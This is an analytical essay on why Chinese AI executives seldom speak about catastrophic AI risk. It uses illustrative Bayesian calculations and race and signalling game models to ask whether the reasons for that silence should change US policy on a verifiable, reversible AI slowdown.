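# What the silence of Chinese AI executives on catastrophic risk implies for policy

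## What Chinese AI executives leave unsaid, and two explanations

Several Chinese companies build large AI models that rank close behind the best American ones. Their executives publicly discuss products, chips, efficiency and competition with the United States, but seldom catastrophic risk. Here that term means the risk that AI causes mass death or an irreversible loss of human control, as distinct from lost jobs, fraud or harmful content. Their American counterparts have discussed it for years. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to slow down.

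Some observers think Chinese AI executives say little about catastrophic risk because they cannot speak freely, while others think the executives are not worried. The two groups reach quite different conclusions about what China would do if the rest of the world tried to make AI development slower or safer.

### The companies and the Party-state

Seven companies matter most. Liang Wenfeng founded and runs DeepSeek, a Hangzhou firm that grew out of a hedge fund and became famous in January 2025 with a cheap model that rivalled American ones. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models. Moonshot AI, led by Yang Zhilin, makes Kimi. Zhipu, which Tang Jie and colleagues spun out of Tsinghua University in 2019, makes GLM. Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat, ByteDance built TikTok and runs the chatbot Doubao, and the search company Baidu makes Ernie. Most of them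 publish at least some open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

All seven answer to the Party-state, meaning the Chinese Communist Party and the government bodies it directs, including regulators and security ministries. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, decides whether a company may offer a chatbot to the public. Securities regulators can delay a share listing. Ministries, state-owned firms and local governments buy AI services, and for a company like Zhipu these sales are the core of the business. A chief executive therefore has to keep the same political authority content as licensor, customer and patron.

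### What they talk about: the AGI-Next summit

On 10 January 2026 Tsinghua and Zhipu hosted AGI-Next in Beijing, a summit on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that would match people across most intellectual work. Tang and Yang gave keynotes, as did Lin Junyang, then Qwen's technical lead. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who had just joined Tencent, appeared by video, and DeepSeek sent nobody. Lin and Yao led research rather than companies, so the event shows how senior technical people talk as much as how chief executives do.

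The speakers mostly discussed engineering. Tang explained why Zhipu had moved from chatbots to coding and agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Yang described a training method that reached the same result with half the data. Lin presented the Qwen range and mentioned that friends in Pakistan kept asking him to support Urdu. A panel then discussed business models, self-learning systems, agents, and the chance that a Chinese company would lead the world in three to five years. Lin put that chance at 20 per cent and called the figure optimistic. Caixin's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026) led with the speakers' view that chatbots had nearly reached their limits and their warning that the gap to the best American models could widen.

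The company speakers mentioned danger twice. Late in his keynote, Yang recounted asking Kimi, his own chatbot, about systems that might help people explore the universe or might threaten humanity. The answer was to continue development, because giving it up would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation. In Wallstreetcn's fuller but rougher translation, *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026), this reads as Yang's own opinion, and he adds that people may manage the risks well. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) presents it as a quotation from the chatbot. Either way, Yang chose to share it with the audience, and it is the only passage in which a company speaker mentioned a threat to humanity as a whole.

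Lin made his remark while discussing self-learning. He wanted models that respond to their surroundings without waiting for a person's instruction, and he thought this posed a larger risk than offensive content. *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (Geopolitechs, 2026) translates his term for this concern as "behavioral safety", where the danger is that the model does something wrong, such as throwing a bomb into a conference venue. Lin compared the remedy to raising a child with the right values, then called models that act without instruction a critical next step.

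The two passages total roughly 300 words in a translation of about 20,000. Lin's example, a bomb that would kill a roomful of people, is not strictly a catastrophe. ChinaTalk's editors cut the proceedings by half and left out his remark, so the count from their version would be even lower.

The moments when catastrophic risk did not come up are more revealing than the total. Yao told the panel that Claude, Anthropic's model, had written 95 per cent of the code for its own project, which he offered as an early case of a system improving itself. Tang wanted machines that set their own training tasks and reward functions, and thought they might one day be conscious. Both men were describing something close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with little human involvement. Many people who fear an AI catastrophe expect it to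 start this way, but Yao and Tang treated it as a technical goal. The moderator asked Lin whether he was afraid, but was referring to the widening gap in computing power.

Zhang Bo, a Tsinghua professor and member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences who does not run a company, gave the longest reflection on danger. Closing the day, he described a widespread fear that AI will surpass people and become a new kind of subject. He thought company leaders might not need to look as far ahead as conscious machines, but did have to consider governance and alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the ends people intend. He doubted, though, that greedy and deceptive humans were the right standard to align a machine with.

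One summit is a small sample, and this one was a technical gathering held just after Zhipu had listed its shares in Hong Kong. A similar American event might not yield many more warnings. But Yang's next speech at a large event was similar. In his March keynote at the state-backed Zhongguancun Forum, he described AI development as converting energy into intelligence and explained how Moonshot makes the conversion more efficient, according to 李 (2026) in *2026中关村论坛* ("Zhongguancun Forum 2026"), a report for the Chinese news site Huanqiu.

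### Who does speak

A group of Chinese AI executives is silent on catastrophic risk, but others in China discuss it explicitly. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the United Nations Security Council in 2023 that AI posed a risk of human extinction, and Chinese state media have published his warnings. In his slide deck *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, he asks what people should do about AI that evolves by itself and learns to exploit human limitations in pursuit of its goals.

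He is in distinguished company. *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a July 2026 document on AI safety (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026), lists among its contributors Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, along with Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. All four are listed under a university or research institute, and the document carries a notice that contributors speak for themselves.

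Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, took part in a July 2024 forum on the safety of the most advanced AI, which Concordia AI (2024), a Beijing organisation working on AI safety, held at Shanghai's World AI Conference. An unsigned text from Tsinghua AIR, the institute he founded, recommends compulsory registration of AI systems above certain capability thresholds, fixed red lines, and the immediate shutdown of any system that crosses one, together with all its copies. The same text forecasts business opportunities at least a hundred times those of the personal computer era, so alarm about AI is evidently compatible with commercial enthusiasm. Zhang's career fits two explanations. He may be able to say more now that he no longer answers for a company's licences and share price, or the kind of person who leaves a company for a university may be the kind who worries.

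The best-known warning from inside the companies came from DeepSeek, but it was not about catastrophic risk. On 7 November 2025 Chen Deli, a senior researcher, represented the firm at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, which the government organises. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, did not attend, although the founders of five other Hangzhou technology companies did. Chen said he was extremely positive about the technology itself, then added the words that Gizmodo used as the title of its article, *I View the Impact It Could Have on Society Negatively*.

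Geopolitechs' *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage* (2025) reports Chen's reasoning. Chen expected a honeymoon of three to five years in which people and AI solve problems together. Within five to ten years, AI would start to replace some workers, and technology companies should act as "whistle-blowers" about which jobs and skills were losing value. In ten to twenty years, AI could replace workers widely and disrupt the social order, and companies would have to act as "guardians" who keep people safe and help rebuild society.

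Chen said that AI could become an independent intelligence and surpass human intelligence. Many arguments about losing control of AI start from that premise, but Chen went on to talk about employment. RTHK's *DeepSeek rep warns of huge job losses as AI improves* (2025) has the emphasis right. It is wrong to cite Chen as a Chinese executive warning of catastrophe, because he is not an executive and his warning was about jobs.

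Chen's speech still bears on how freely people at AI companies can speak. Thorbecke (2025), in *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse*, wrote that the warning strayed onto a subject Beijing had long tried to suppress, yet Chen delivered it on a government stage. Thorbecke also notes that people from DeepSeek rarely appear in public. Liang's last public appearance before that conference was a meeting with President Xi Jinping in February 2025. Because Liang rarely speaks publicly about anything, we can infer little from his silence on extinction.

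Criticism of the whole pursuit of AGI has also come from within a large company. In *The Road to AGI May Have Been Wrong From the Start*, Qian translates an essay from Tencent's research institute that argues humanity is being pushed to run the wrong race. The essay came from a corporate think tank rather than the chief executive, but a blanket ban on such criticism would have prevented its publication.

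### The constraint reading

On the constraint reading, executives stay quiet because speaking could hurt them politically or commercially, whatever they believe. The mildest consequence is official displeasure, shown by a telephone call or a withheld invitation. A more serious one is retaliation by regulators, who can delay an approval or open an investigation. In the worst case, a company can lose state favour, and with it government contracts, subsidised computing power and protection from other officials.

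Talk of catastrophe could plausibly provoke any of these. China's leadership has made spreading AI through the economy a national aim. A chief executive who called the technology a threat to human survival would be implying that the aim is reckless, or that the regulators who approved his products had failed. He might also give foreign governments that want to keep advanced chips out of China an argument for doing so. Executives can imagine the reaction, helped by a famous example, and that is enough to keep them quiet even if no official forbids such talk.

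On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, told a finance conference in Shanghai that Chinese banks had a pawnshop mentality and that regulators were stifling innovation. He also controlled Ant Group, a payments and lending company about to raise some $34 billion in what would have been the largest initial public offering ever. On 2 November four financial agencies summoned him and Ant's top managers. The next day the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the listing, two days before trading was due to begin. Ma disappeared from public view for almost three months, and in April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for abusing its market position.

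Every Chinese technology executive knows this story, and it shows that the state will hurt even its most celebrated entrepreneur. But it is a less exact guide to AI. Ma attacked the financial regulators days before he needed their goodwill, and they had other grounds to act, since Ant arranged enormous volumes of consumer credit while putting up little of its own capital, and new draft rules on online lending came out the same week. There is no well-known case of a Chinese executive suffering for a warning about AI catastrophe. Zeng and others speak so openly about the risk that the subject itself does not seem taboo. The constraint reading is more plausible if the constraint depends on the speaker's position, because a chief executive who warns about AI is commenting on the state's industrial policy and his own product, while a professor who does so is giving advice.

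### The unconcern reading

One explanation is that executives stay quiet because they think catastrophe is unlikely, distant or not their problem. Three beliefs could lead them to this view, and AGI-Next offers some evidence on the first two.

One explanation is that the executives think dangerous AI is far off. Tang recalled once drawing up a planning page for AGI for Alibaba that covered thirty years. Lin thought the technology was advancing linearly and only felt explosive to the public. Someone who thinks the risk is distant can take it seriously and still put off dealing with it.

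Another belief is that AI is a tool, and that people do not lose control of tools. Zhang Bo wanted AI treated as a general-purpose technology, like water or electricity. This belief fits the company speakers less well than outsiders often suppose. Yang's account of his talk with Kimi included the thought that AI may be more than an ordinary tool, and Tang considered the possibility of machine consciousness. Yang's position was closer to a bet that people can probably manage the risks, which he accepts are real, and that stopping would mean giving up too much. That still counts as unconcern here, but a new argument about danger would not change his position much, because he already accepts the danger.

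The third is that the state will handle it. On The Cognitive Revolution podcast's *Chinese AI*, Concordia AI's chief executive Brian Tse described Chinese rules that require consumer AI products to be tested before release, and national safety standards that explicitly address loss of control. Executives who work under such rules may feel that public safety is the government's job and compliance is theirs. The rules do not show that they feel this way, and public remarks provide little evidence. Private remarks, such as those in a leaked account of a DeepSeek investor meeting, are a separate kind of evidence.

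### Both at once, and the position of a follower

Both explanations can be true of the same executive, although the public argument tends to treat them as rivals. Constraint is about what would happen to him if he spoke, while unconcern is about what he believes. An executive who cannot speak freely may also be unworried, in which case lifting the constraint would produce no warnings from him. Another under the same constraint may be worried but keep quiet for fear of officials. Seven companies could easily contain several combinations, and an executive's views and constraints may change as his models improve.

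Chinese executives also have a commercial motive for silence, which would apply even if they did not fear the Party and had no settled view about extinction. Their companies are behind. Lin estimated that American companies had ten to a hundred times as much computing power, and said that serving existing customers used up most of what Alibaba had. A company that is behind gains little by alarming people. Customers may hesitate, investors may ask about liability, and strict new rules could lock in the American lead. A warning can advertise the power of a leading company's systems, but it sounds like an excuse when it comes from a company that is trying to catch up. Companies that release open-weight models have a further reason to stay quiet, because they cannot easily call a model dangerous and then let anyone download it. If this commercial motive explains much of the silence, Chinese executives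 should speak more about catastrophic risk as the gap closes, even if Beijing's tolerance and their own opinions about the distant future stay the same.

Three policy choices depend on how much weight each explanation deserves. The United States has to decide whether it can assume that China will not accept a slowdown, a deliberate limit on how fast the most capable AI systems are developed. That assumption has some support if executives are sincerely unconcerned, but if they are being kept quiet, their willingness to accept a slowdown is unknown. Governments and private funders have to decide how much to invest in talks, including unofficial meetings of scholars and company staff and channels between serving officials. Private talks are more useful if the participants hold views they cannot express openly at home. Outsiders who want China to take catastrophic risk more seriously have to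 choose whom to persuade. An unworried executive might be persuaded and then change his company's practice, but one who is being kept quiet would still need the Party-state's permission to voice concern.

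## What silence can show, and when it should change policy

A government that wants to learn from the silence of Chinese AI executives has to ask how far it should lower its estimate of the probability that the executives, and the Party-state behind them, worry about catastrophe. It also has to ask whether the lower estimate would change its best policy, since even a large change in the estimate can leave the best policy the same. A worked example covers both questions. Its numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often worried executives keep quiet or what a slowdown would be worth to Beijing. The example is useful mainly for showing which of these unknowns matter.

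### Hidden views and missing views

The social scientist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" in 1987 and developed the idea in his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*. In a passage that Econlib's *the prevalence of preference falsification* quotes, he distinguishes a private preference, which a person would express without social pressure, from a public preference, which the person conveys to others. Preference falsification means choosing a public preference that differs from the private one because of that pressure.

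An executive who never mentions extinction does not quite fit this definition, because he conveys no preference. A newspaper explainer in The Hindu uses a looser version, in which keeping a belief to oneself for fear of a backlash already counts. The looser version suits the constraint reading better, though a Chinese chief executive has more to fear from regulators and customers than from public opinion. A worried executive who promises a splendid future on stage does meet the strict definition, so public optimism is no better a guide to an executive's beliefs than silence.

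Preference falsification can also reinforce itself. If each executive takes the others' silence as a sign that nobody else is worried, each has one more reason to stay quiet. Officials in Beijing may draw the same conclusion, even if the executives are silent because the Party-state discourages warnings.

Kuran's concept describes something that may be happening, but we can't use it to tell whether a particular silent person is hiding anything, because people with nothing to hide are silent too. We would also need to estimate how common each kind of silence is.

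### What an observer can infer about the executives

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence. It multiplies the starting odds of a hypothesis by how likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is false.

Imagine 200 Chinese AI executives, of whom 100 are concerned about catastrophic risk and 100 are not. Among the unconcerned, 95 say nothing about the risk and five mention it anyway, perhaps to please a foreign audience. Suppose first that executives can speak freely, and that only 30 of the 100 concerned ones keep quiet. The silent group then has 125 members, of whom 30 are concerned. An observer who learns that an executive is silent should therefore lower the estimated chance that the executive is concerned from 50 to 24 per cent.

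Now suppose that constraint silences 90 of the concerned executives. The silent group grows to 185, of whom 90 are concerned, so the chance that a silent executive is concerned is 49 per cent.

If executives cannot speak freely, their silence hardly changes the probability that they are worried. The observer who started at 50 per cent has barely moved, and one who started at 20 per cent would end at 19 per cent, against 7 per cent if executives could speak freely. Constraint is therefore a reason to reject the argument that executives are unconcerned because they are silent, but it is not evidence that they are secretly worried.

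In practice, an observer does not know how strong the constraint is. If he thinks the free and constrained cases are equally likely, silence lowers his estimate of concern to 39 per cent. It also raises his estimate that executives are constrained from 50 to 60 per cent, because silence is more common when they are. Silence is therefore modest evidence both that executives are unconcerned and that they are constrained, which may be one reason people on each side of the dispute think it confirms their view.

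The number of silent executives adds less evidence than one might expect, because the heads of the seven leading companies hardly decide independently whether to speak. All seven remember what happened to Jack Ma and answer to the same regulators. If one shared cause silences them all, their seven silences carry about as much information as one. The number would matter more if they shared one view of the risk but each decided independently whether to speak. In that case, if they could speak freely, seven silences would cut the chance that they are concerned to well under 1 per cent. Even under constraint it would fall to 41 per cent, because the small difference between a 90 per cent chance of silence for a concerned executive and a 95 per cent chance for an unconcerned one accumulates over seven cases.

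One candid warning from a chief executive should shift an observer's estimate far more than his silence does, even if constraint deters concerned executives more than unconcerned ones. If executives can speak freely, 75 of the 200 mention the risk and 70 of those are concerned, or 93 per cent. Under constraint, only ten concerned executives speak. If all five unconcerned speakers still do, the concerned share falls to 67 per cent. If constraint deters them in the same proportion as the concerned, it stays at 93 per cent.

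### From the executives to the Party-state

Executives do not make Chinese policy, but their views are some evidence of the state's, because officials consult them, read the same research and depend on them for technical advice. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the state is concerned about catastrophic risk if executives are, and a 40 per cent chance if they are not. If executives can speak freely, their silence implies a 24 per cent chance that they are concerned, and the chance that the state is concerned is 0.24 × 0.6 + 0.76 × 0.4, or about 45 per cent. If they cannot speak freely, the same calculation gives about 50 per cent.

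A gap of 25 percentage points about the executives has shrunk to five about the state, and its size depends on how closely the state's views follow theirs. It would stay at 25 points if the two always agreed and vanish if they were unrelated. An American official who wants to infer Chinese policy from the executives' silence therefore has to defend a claim about how Beijing forms its views, which matters as much as his claims about the executives.

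The calculation assumes that someone who already knew what the executives believed would learn nothing more about the state from their silence. This is doubtful, because the state may be causing the silence. Suppose a state that is unconcerned about catastrophe is twice as likely to suppress warnings as one that is concerned. Learning that it does suppress them would then lower the chance that the state is concerned from 50 to 33 per cent. That would be stronger evidence of an unconcerned state than learning that the executives are sincerely unconcerned, which left the chance at 45 per cent.

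The opposite inference is also possible, since a government that takes a danger seriously may prefer to manage it quietly to avoid alarm. Chinese state media have also published Zeng Yi's warnings about extinction, which is hard to reconcile with a general policy of suppression. But anyone who argues that China might cooperate on the grounds that the state constrains what its executives say should explain why it constrains them, because some of the possible reasons would make cooperation less likely.

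### Slowing and racing

Whether this should change American policy depends on what each side stands to gain and lose. In this example, the United States and China each choose to slow AI development or to race, without seeing the other's choice. The scores are again illustrative, and higher is better.

| Outcome for one side | Score if it is concerned | Score if it is unconcerned |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides slow | 4 | 4 |
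| It races while the other slows | 3 | 5 |
| Both sides race | 2 | 2 |
| It slows while the other races | 0 | 0 |

The columns differ in one entry. A concerned side would rather slow down together with its rival than race ahead alone, because its own racing might cause the catastrophe it fears, while an unconcerned side sees a rival's slowdown only as a chance to win.

An unconcerned China races whatever the United States does. If the United States slows, China scores 5 by racing and 4 by slowing. If the United States races, China scores 2 by racing and 0 by slowing.

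A concerned China has a harder decision. Let q be the probability that the United States slows. Slowing is worth 4q to China on average, while racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q, so slowing is better only when q is above 2/3. A concerned Chinese leadership that gave an American slowdown a 60 per cent chance would race, because it would expect 2.6 from racing and 2.4 from slowing.

Outsiders could not tell that leadership from an unconcerned one. Chinese companies kept releasing models after Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown, which is consistent with either kind of leadership. The American laboratory heads who signed the 2023 statement on extinction also went on building more capable models, so continued development does not rule out concern.

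*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, opposed a moratorium on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The institute pointed to Alibaba chief executive Eddie Wu's plan to build such a system with more than $53 billion of investment. The plan is good evidence that Alibaba was racing, but poor evidence about whether Alibaba or Beijing would continue if the United States stopped.

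The same arithmetic applies to the United States. An unconcerned China never slows, so China is at most as likely to slow as it is to be concerned. The probability that it is concerned was 45 or 50 per cent, depending on how silence is read, and both figures are below the 2/3 threshold. If the two sides must choose at the same moment, a concerned United States should race under either reading.

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) begins with Rousseau's Stag Hunt, in which hunters will catch a stag if they all hold their posts, but one who runs off after a rabbit leaves the rest with nothing. Each hunter prefers the stag but will chase a rabbit if he expects the others to. Two concerned sides in the AI example have the same preferences. An unconcerned side has the preferences of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is the best choice whatever the other player does. The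 security dilemma makes cooperation harder, because many of the steps a state takes to protect itself leave other states less secure, even when it has no wish to threaten them.

Jervis also quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if Britain alone built a line, if Russia alone did, and if both did, and concluded that building was better on balance. He never mentioned the possibility that neither would build, and Jervis says this omission strongly biased the analysis. Supporters of the race argument, which holds that the United States should not slow AI development because China will not, make the same omission when they compare only an American lead with a Chinese one.

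### Racing with full knowledge of the danger

Formal work on AI races gives further reasons not to assume that developers who race are unconcerned about risk. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus precaution wins, and its level of precaution is the probability that its system works safely. The model also includes enmity, a measure of how much each team minds a rival's success. At an enmity of 1, a rival's victory is as bad for a team as a disaster.

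The teams all understand the danger perfectly, so teaching them more about it would change nothing. Rivalry makes them reckless. Take two teams with an enmity of 1, where enmity measures how much each minds losing. If they know nothing about anyone's capability, and capabilities vary over the same range as precautions, each team takes half the precautions it could and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five such teams it is 80 per cent. If the two teams' enmity is halved, they take every precaution and the risk disappears.

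*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a harsher model, in which the winner takes nearly everything. It finds that the size of the catastrophic risk then doesn't affect whether a player delays or deploys. It describes a "suicide region", in which players rush to deploy even though they expect a negative risk-adjusted outcome. If real competition resembled this, even proof that Chinese leaders feared catastrophe would give little reason to expect them to delay.

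Chinese companies are also behind, and a follower may have reason to race even when cooperation is working. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms developing AI while safety improves steadily. Disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm gets ahead of the safety level, and it would end both firms' profits. In the paper's cooperative pattern, the leader races to a chosen distance above the safety level, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. A firm that is behind always races, which adds no danger while it catches up because the danger depends on the leader.

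Fudenberg and Koh model competition between firms, though they think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, the fact that companies behind the frontier are racing is weak evidence of what they would do once they reached it. What a Chinese company did when it caught up with a paused American one would be better evidence.

In this model, unlike the winner-takes-all case, the level of danger affects whether firms race. An equilibrium is a pattern that neither firm can gain by departing from alone. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is an equilibrium and the cooperative pattern is not. At intermediate risk both are equilibria, and at high risk only the cooperative pattern is. Two firms with identical beliefs about danger could therefore race or pause at intermediate risk, depending on what each expects the other to do.

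### Letting the United States move first

So far each side has had to guess what the other will do. Now suppose the United States moves first and visibly, and China responds. If the United States slows down, a concerned China will slow down too, because it gets 4 by joining and 3 by racing. An unconcerned China will race. If p is the probability that China is concerned, slowing is worth 4p to the United States. If the United States races, China will race whatever it believes, and both sides get 2. Slowing is therefore the better choice when p is above 1/2.

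The threshold is lower than 2/3 because a concerned China no longer has to guess what the United States will do, which leaves only China's preferences in doubt.

The threshold falls much further if a failed attempt does less harm. Slowing alone scores 0 on the assumption that the United States stands still while China takes the lead for good. If inspectors can check what China is doing, and American companies can speed up again when China fails to slow, the United States loses a few months of its lead. Suppose this outcome scores 1.5. Slowing is then worth 4p + 1.5(1 − p), which exceeds 2 whenever p is above 1/5.

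On these numbers, a reversible slowdown is worth trying even if China is probably unconcerned. With a 24 per cent chance that China is concerned, the slowdown would most likely fail, but failure would score only half a point less than mutual racing, while success would score two points more.

Jervis thought the harm a state would suffer if exploited was the strongest force behind the security dilemma. A state that can survive being cheated has "a margin of time and error" and need not react to the first ambiguous sign of threat. His example was the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme believed the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union gained a lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe all but certain. He also recommended inspection, and splitting one large bargain into a series of small ones so that each side can see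 how the other behaves before it risks much.

The size of the margin for AI is uncertain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates it with a model in which a follower advances through its own research and by absorbing the leader's discoveries. In the paper's example, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from the leader. When the leader stops, the follower has less left to absorb as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch up rather than six. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months.

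The margin also shrinks during a pause, because computing power keeps growing and a side that cheats later can cheat faster. By month 24 of Gan's pause, the follower could catch up in 5.74 months. An agreement that both sides would enter voluntarily stops being sustainable after month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, and doubling it rules the agreement out from the start. Gan's numbers are also illustrative, and several come from judgements in a published scenario. They suggest that a score of 1.5 for being left alone might be reasonable early in a slowdown and too high later. As the score falls towards 0, the necessary chance of Chinese concern rises from 1/5 back towards 1/2.

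Detection matters in a similar way in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which examines how chips with built-in controls could support an agreement. In the paper's model, the agreement is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth 0, and the value of cheating depends partly on how likely the first side to break the agreement is to win the race that follows. If detection is rapid, that chance may be close to 50 per cent. If winning is worth 2, losing is worth 0, and the race has a 20 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, then cheating is worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.8, less than keeping the agreement. If slow detection raises the cheater's chance of winning to 80 per cent, cheating is worth 1.28, which puts the agreement at risk.

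In Armstrong and colleagues' model of two competing teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent when the teams can see each other's capabilities, because a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Fudenberg and Koh, however, find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. The two results are compatible because teams in the first model choose their precautions once, while firms in the second can keep responding to what they see. Inspection helps a slowdown if each side has time to act on the findings, but may do harm if it only reveals how close the race is.

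### Why a slowdown has to cost something

If the United States can easily reverse a slowdown, Chinese leaders may suspect that it plans to speed up again once China has slowed. The example avoids this problem by assuming that the United States is concerned and that China knows it. But Chinese officials may have as much trouble reading American intentions as Americans have reading theirs.

*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) argues that two states in this position can convince each other that they are trustworthy through costly signals, which are actions that an untrustworthy state would be unwilling to take. Such signals can work if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. Mikhail Gorbachev's withdrawals from Eastern Europe in the late 1980s are a standard example, because an expansionist Soviet leader would not have made them.

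The right size for a gesture is hard to choose. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) sets out Kydd's model as a game of two rounds. A hostile player may cooperate in a trivial first round in order to cheat in an important second one, while a benign player may refuse to cooperate in a first round that is too important, for fear of being cheated. Only benign players cooperate when the stakes are between these extremes, so cooperation is then informative. With the paper's scores and a 25 per cent chance that the other side is benign, the stakes of the first round have to be between half those of the second and equal to them. If the United States and China each made a token pause of a few days, neither would learn anything about the other's intentions.

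Yoder and Haynes then had people play the game in a laboratory. As Kydd predicted, benign players recognised each other best when the first-round stakes were intermediate. But they cooperated much less often than the model predicts, and low initial trust reduced cooperation more than predicted. This is a reason to treat the threshold of 1/5 as optimistic, although laboratory subjects are not heads of government. A concerned China might fail to answer an American slowdown simply because its leaders did not believe it.

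Words are weaker signals than actions. Jervis noted that a state seeking cooperation has reason to exaggerate what it would gain from cooperating and understate what it would gain from cheating. A public warning from a Chinese executive would be strong evidence about that executive, who has much to lose by speaking. A government's reassuring statement deserves less weight if the government risks nothing by making it.

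### When the meaning of silence would change the decision

The chance that the Chinese state is concerned about catastrophic risk is about 45 per cent on one reading of the silence and 50 per cent on the other. If both countries choose at once, slowing down is worthwhile for the United States only if that chance is above 67 per cent, and both estimates are below that. If the United States moves first with a slowdown it can check and reverse, the threshold is 20 per cent, and both estimates are well above it. The dispute about silence therefore does not change the American decision in either case.

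The dispute over why the executives are silent would affect policy if the threshold for acting fell between the two estimates. The closest threshold is 1/2, for a visible first move with no protection against being left alone, but the constrained estimate is just below it, at 49.7 per cent before rounding. The dispute would matter more if the Party-state's views followed the executives' exactly. The estimates for the state would then be 24 and 49 per cent, and the threshold for a slowdown with weaker safeguards, in which being left alone scored 1, would lie between them at one in three. The United States should try such a slowdown under the constraint reading and should not under the unconcern reading, provided that the executives could have spoken freely.

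An American government therefore gains more from better verification than from a better explanation of why Chinese executives are quiet. Better verification lowers the threshold from 50 to 20 per cent, while settling the argument about silence moves the estimate by five points, or 25 at most.

### How far to trust the example

The table of scores simplifies by treating each country as one player with one set of beliefs. In both countries, ministries, companies and armed forces want different things, and who can set the pace of development in China is a separate question. A US president might promise a slowdown that companies resist or a successor cancels. Jervis made the general point that even committed decision-makers cannot bind their successors. A slowdown that depends on one concerned leader may not last, so it is worth less than the 4 in the table.

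Researchers also disagree about the scores. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), in its section on geopolitics, defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A country that pauses alone always loses on this measure, and the authors conclude that the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma. But the measure has no term for catastrophe, which they treat as a more distant risk than defeat by a rival, so concern about catastrophe could not change either side's choice. The game therefore describes two governments that are unconcerned about catastrophe, and researchers dispute whether real governments resemble them.

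Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, their term for a Stag Hunt. States would race only if they expected superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage, but a system that powerful would also make racing extremely dangerous. Losing control of it would be disastrous, and a state might attack a rival's data centres to stop the rival from finishing it.

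Their argument implies that unconcern about catastrophic risk makes a Chinese slowdown less likely but doesn't rule it out. A Chinese leadership that had no fear of losing control of AI could still fear an American attack, or a war that neither side wanted. It could also slow development to protect jobs or social order. Any of these might bring the score for racing alone below 4, and China would then respond to an American slowdown as a concerned side does.

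Concern also comes in degrees, which the two columns don't show. If a mildly worried side scores 3.5 for racing alone rather than 3, it will slow without seeing the other's choice only if the other is at least 80 per cent likely to slow. If a very worried side scores mutual racing at −1, which is worse than slowing alone, it will slow whatever the other does. Continued Chinese racing is therefore evidence against extreme concern, though it fits moderate concern well.

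A visible first move makes these differences less important, because any side that scores racing alone below 4 will respond to it. An American government deciding whether to go first needs to believe only that Chinese leaders would prefer a shared slowdown to a solitary lead. Mild concern about the risk is enough for them to have that preference, even if they don't greatly fear extinction.

Roussel and colleagues treat concern as a matter of degree, measured by how bad a state thinks losing control of superintelligence would be, and find four possible situations. Both states pause if their concern is very high, and both race if it is low, which is most likely when they are nearly level. In between, both may prefer a shared pause but need to trust each other, or the leader may pause while the follower races to overtake it. People who make the race argument fear this last case, which requires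 a follower that sees a real chance of winning and has fairly low concern about losing control. The analysis assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and a government that doubted this figure would place itself differently among the four situations.

The table sets out what each reading would imply for the three policy choices if it were correct.

| Policy choice | If the constraint reading is right | If the unconcern reading is right |
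|---|---|---|
| Whether the United States may assume that China will not slow down | Silence gives this assumption almost no support. Other evidence has to decide, including evidence about why the Party-state constrains executives. | Silence gives it some support, limited by how closely the Party-state's views follow the executives'. A slowdown that the United States can check and reverse may still be worth trying. |
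| How much dialogues are worth | Unofficial meetings may bring out private views that executives cannot publish, whether worried or not. Only officials can relax the constraint or commit China to anything. | Unofficial meetings are useful for presenting evidence, and are unlikely to uncover much hidden worry. Officials can still discuss accidents and inspection without agreeing about the danger. |
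| Whom outsiders should try to persuade | Mainly the Party-state, because an executive who changes his mind still cannot say so safely. | Executives, who may change their own companies' practice, and the Party-state separately, because its views may differ from theirs. |

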